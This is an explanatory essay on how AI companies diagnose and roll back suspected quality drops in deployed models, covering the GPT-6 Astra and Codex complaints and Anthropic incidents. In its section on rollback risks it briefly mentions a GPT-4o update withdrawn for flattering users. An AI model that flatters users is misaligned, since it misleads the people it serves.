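- "Skills", sets of instructions that users had written for earlier models, triggered too often or stopped the model from checking its own work.
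- An optional experiment in managing context could make the model stop early or reply to old messages. It affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 people.
- Some misconfigured engines had caused a measurable loss of quality in the small part of traffic that passed through them.

OpenAI acknowledged these faults, but it is unclear whether they explain most of the complaints. OpenAI did not say how much quality fell, and the experiment reached few people.

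Complaints continued after the fixes. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) reported three days later that a new version of the app had only partly helped. Based on forum posts, 快科技 thought that Chinese-language users were worst affected and that OpenAI was sending many of them to a weaker model. It also observed that similar complaints follow almost every major release within days. It suspected a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits, though fading novelty would produce the same pattern.

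快科技 recommended a web page that tries to identify the model behind a chat. The user asks the model for random choices and pastes the answers into the page, which compares them with each model's typical pattern. Such a test could show that another model had answered, but not that GPT-6 Astra had got worse. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of genuine sessions and 10,000 people tried it on the genuine model, about 500 would see a false sign of a downgrade, and they would be the most likely to post their results.

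Artificial Analysis's launch-day scores could have served as a baseline, but neither Chinese report cites a repeat of the same tests in mid-September. The case for a real quality drop therefore depends on OpenAI's list of faults, which is good evidence that something was wrong but gives little indication of how much quality fell.

### Finding the cause

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints a year earlier, after the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. Its main product figures and its staff's own use showed no decline. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes how a team spent a week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. Together with Anthropic's two incidents, the investigation suggests a procedure:

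1. **Collect traceable reports.** Each report should record the model, app version, settings and server. OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had produced it.
2. **Run fixed prompts every day.** They should go through the public product, on every platform, with answers that a program can check.
3. **Run known versions beside them.** If an old version with unchanged weights scores lower too, the cause is probably the grader or the serving software rather than the new weights.
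4. **Split the results** by product, platform, hardware and app version.
5. **Undo one change at a time** and repeat the tests.
6. **Return some users to the old version at random** and compare them with those who stay on the new one.

The daily prompts are useful only if they resemble what users do. Tests that called Anthropic's API directly would have missed all three of the 2026 changes. To catch the bug that deleted reasoning, a test would have had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it.

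They also have limited precision. With 200 tasks and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error on the difference between two days is up to about 8 points, and between two weeks about 3 points. The misrouting bug would show within a week if it consistently affected 16% of requests, but at 0.8% it would never show unless the team analyzed each server separately.

A test that finds no drop in quality may be unable to detect one. The team can check this by running it on a version with a deliberate fault, such as one that discards its reasoning after each turn. If the faulty version scores no lower, the test's failure to find a problem in the update is little evidence that users are wrong.

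Splitting the results helped OpenAI find one of the causes. The team built statistical models that related hourly user retention to the app version, operating system, server cluster, hardware and other features of each request. Retention was slightly lower on older hardware. That alone would have been weak evidence, because the users served by older machines may have differed in other ways. But evaluations run on each type of hardware also found that the older machines did worse, and OpenAI removed them.

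When any of many changes could have caused a fault, the team can undo half of them, see whether the fault disappears, and continue with the half that contains it. For 60 changes this takes about six rounds, if a single change caused the fault and the test is reliable. OpenAI instead removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and planned to remove 80 more. This made the system simpler to search, but if quality had improved after the first 60, nobody could have told which flag had caused the problem.

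Changes can also do harm only in combination. Anthropic's length limit hurt coding together with other changes to the prompt. Suppose two new lines have these effects on a test:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Old prompt | 80% |
| Old prompt + line A | 80% |
| Old prompt + line B | 80% |
| Old prompt + both lines | 74% |

Ablations should start from the version that users have. A team that removed either line alone from the faulty prompt would see the score recover, but if it instead added each line separately to the old prompt, it would find no problem with either.

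In a week of investigation, OpenAI found no single large cause for the complaints about Codex. A bug in how the software restricted the model's output made it switch languages mid-sentence, but in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Sessions increasingly used "compaction", in which the model summarises a long conversation and starts again from the summary, and tests confirmed that repeated compaction reduced performance. People had also connected more outside tools to Codex, making their setups more complex. Other possible causes proved harmless, including changes to the prompt over two months and two stray line breaks in the text sent to the model. Part of the decline was therefore real for the people who experienced it, although much of it came from changes in how they used Codex.

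OpenAI then made the team permanent. In May 2026, according to AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Sottiaux acknowledged two bugs that had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and announced the next day that the fix was complete. The misrouting at Anthropic had lasted much longer, a month, but the Codex bugs may have been easier to see.

### What a recovery after rollback shows

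A rollback adds a third period to the before-and-after comparison. Call the average before the update A₁, during it B, and after the rollback A₂. If the three periods are equally long,

estimated effect = B − (A₁ + A₂) / 2.

Suppose approval is 74% before the update, 70% with it and 73% after the rollback. The estimated effect is 70 minus the average of 74 and 73, or −3.5 points. Comparing approval only before and after the release would give a loss of 4 points, while comparing it only before and after the rollback would give a loss of 3. A steady downward drift of half a point per period explains the difference, and averaging the two periods without the update cancels it.

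This is stronger evidence than a single step because any other explanation has to account for two changes in opposite directions, on the dates of the release and the rollback. That rules out a slow change in the user base, but not an exam period that began and ended around those dates.

Companies roll back when the figures are at their worst, so some recovery would follow anyway through regression to the mean. Waves of complaints also subside by themselves. If a company rolls back on a day with 400 complaints, and public interest in the subject halves every four days, complaints will fall to about 120 a day within a week even if the rollback did nothing. Results on fixed prompts don't depend on public interest, so they are a better measure of recovery.

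When a company makes several changes close together, it can also be hard to tell which one reduced complaints. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic corrected the routing of Sonnet 4 and rolled back the faulty code on Haiku 3.5. Either change could have caused an overall fall in complaints after that day, but the company could separate their effects by looking at complaints about each model. That isn't possible when the changes reach the same users. In April 2026, Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits three days after its last fix to Claude Code, so any improvement in users' mood that week might have come as much from the free usage as from the fix.

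A lack of improvement after the rollback doesn't prove the update was harmless either. Saved memories and half-finished projects may still contain the faulty version's mistakes, and users who have lost trust may keep complaining about answers they would once have accepted. A team should look first at new conversations by people who never used the faulty version.

A company can remove most of this doubt by returning a randomly chosen half of its users to the old version today and the other half two or three days later. If approval during those days is 74% in the first group and 70.5% in the second, news, season and fading interest can't explain the gap. About 2,600 users who give ratings in each group would be enough to detect a difference of that size. The second group gets bad answers for a few more days, which is acceptable if the problem is clumsy prose but not if it is dangerous advice.

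Engineers can get further evidence without involving users by reapplying the suspected change on a test server and rerunning the fixed prompts. If the fault repeatedly returns with the change and disappears without it, coincidence is unlikely.

### Rolling back before the cause is known

Diagnosis can take weeks, and users get the faulty version in the meantime. BoundaryML (2025), in notes to a podcast about Anthropic's first incident, advises teams to roll back immediately and investigate later. Whether that is right depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the update is harmful, H the daily harm if it is, and B the daily benefit that users lose if the team withdraws a good update. Rolling back is better when

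p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + H).

If a faulty update wastes nine minutes of the average user's day and a good one saves one minute, the team should roll back once the probability that the update is faulty exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, even if the update is probably fine. If the two amounts are equal, the team should wait until harm is more likely than not.

The number of complaints is a poor guide to p. A few reproducible examples of a new kind of error, such as Thai characters in English answers, should raise p more than thousands of posts saying that the model feels worse. A jump in complaints within hours of a release should also raise p more than such posts, even if the release seemed routine.

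In September 2025, Anthropic also rolled back the code on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the compiler fault on that model. They knew the same code had harmed Haiku 3.5, and the old code was ready to use.

Rolling back to an older version isn't always safe. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it went back to a version that may already have been too sycophantic. An older version may also lack a security fix or a safeguard for people in crisis, and its faults may be worse than the ones users are complaining about. In that case, it is better to switch off only the suspected part with a feature flag, or to choose a different earlier version.

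Before rolling back, the team should save the faulty configuration and, where privacy rules allow, a sample of the requests that failed. A bug that depends on server load may be impossible to recreate after the servers change.
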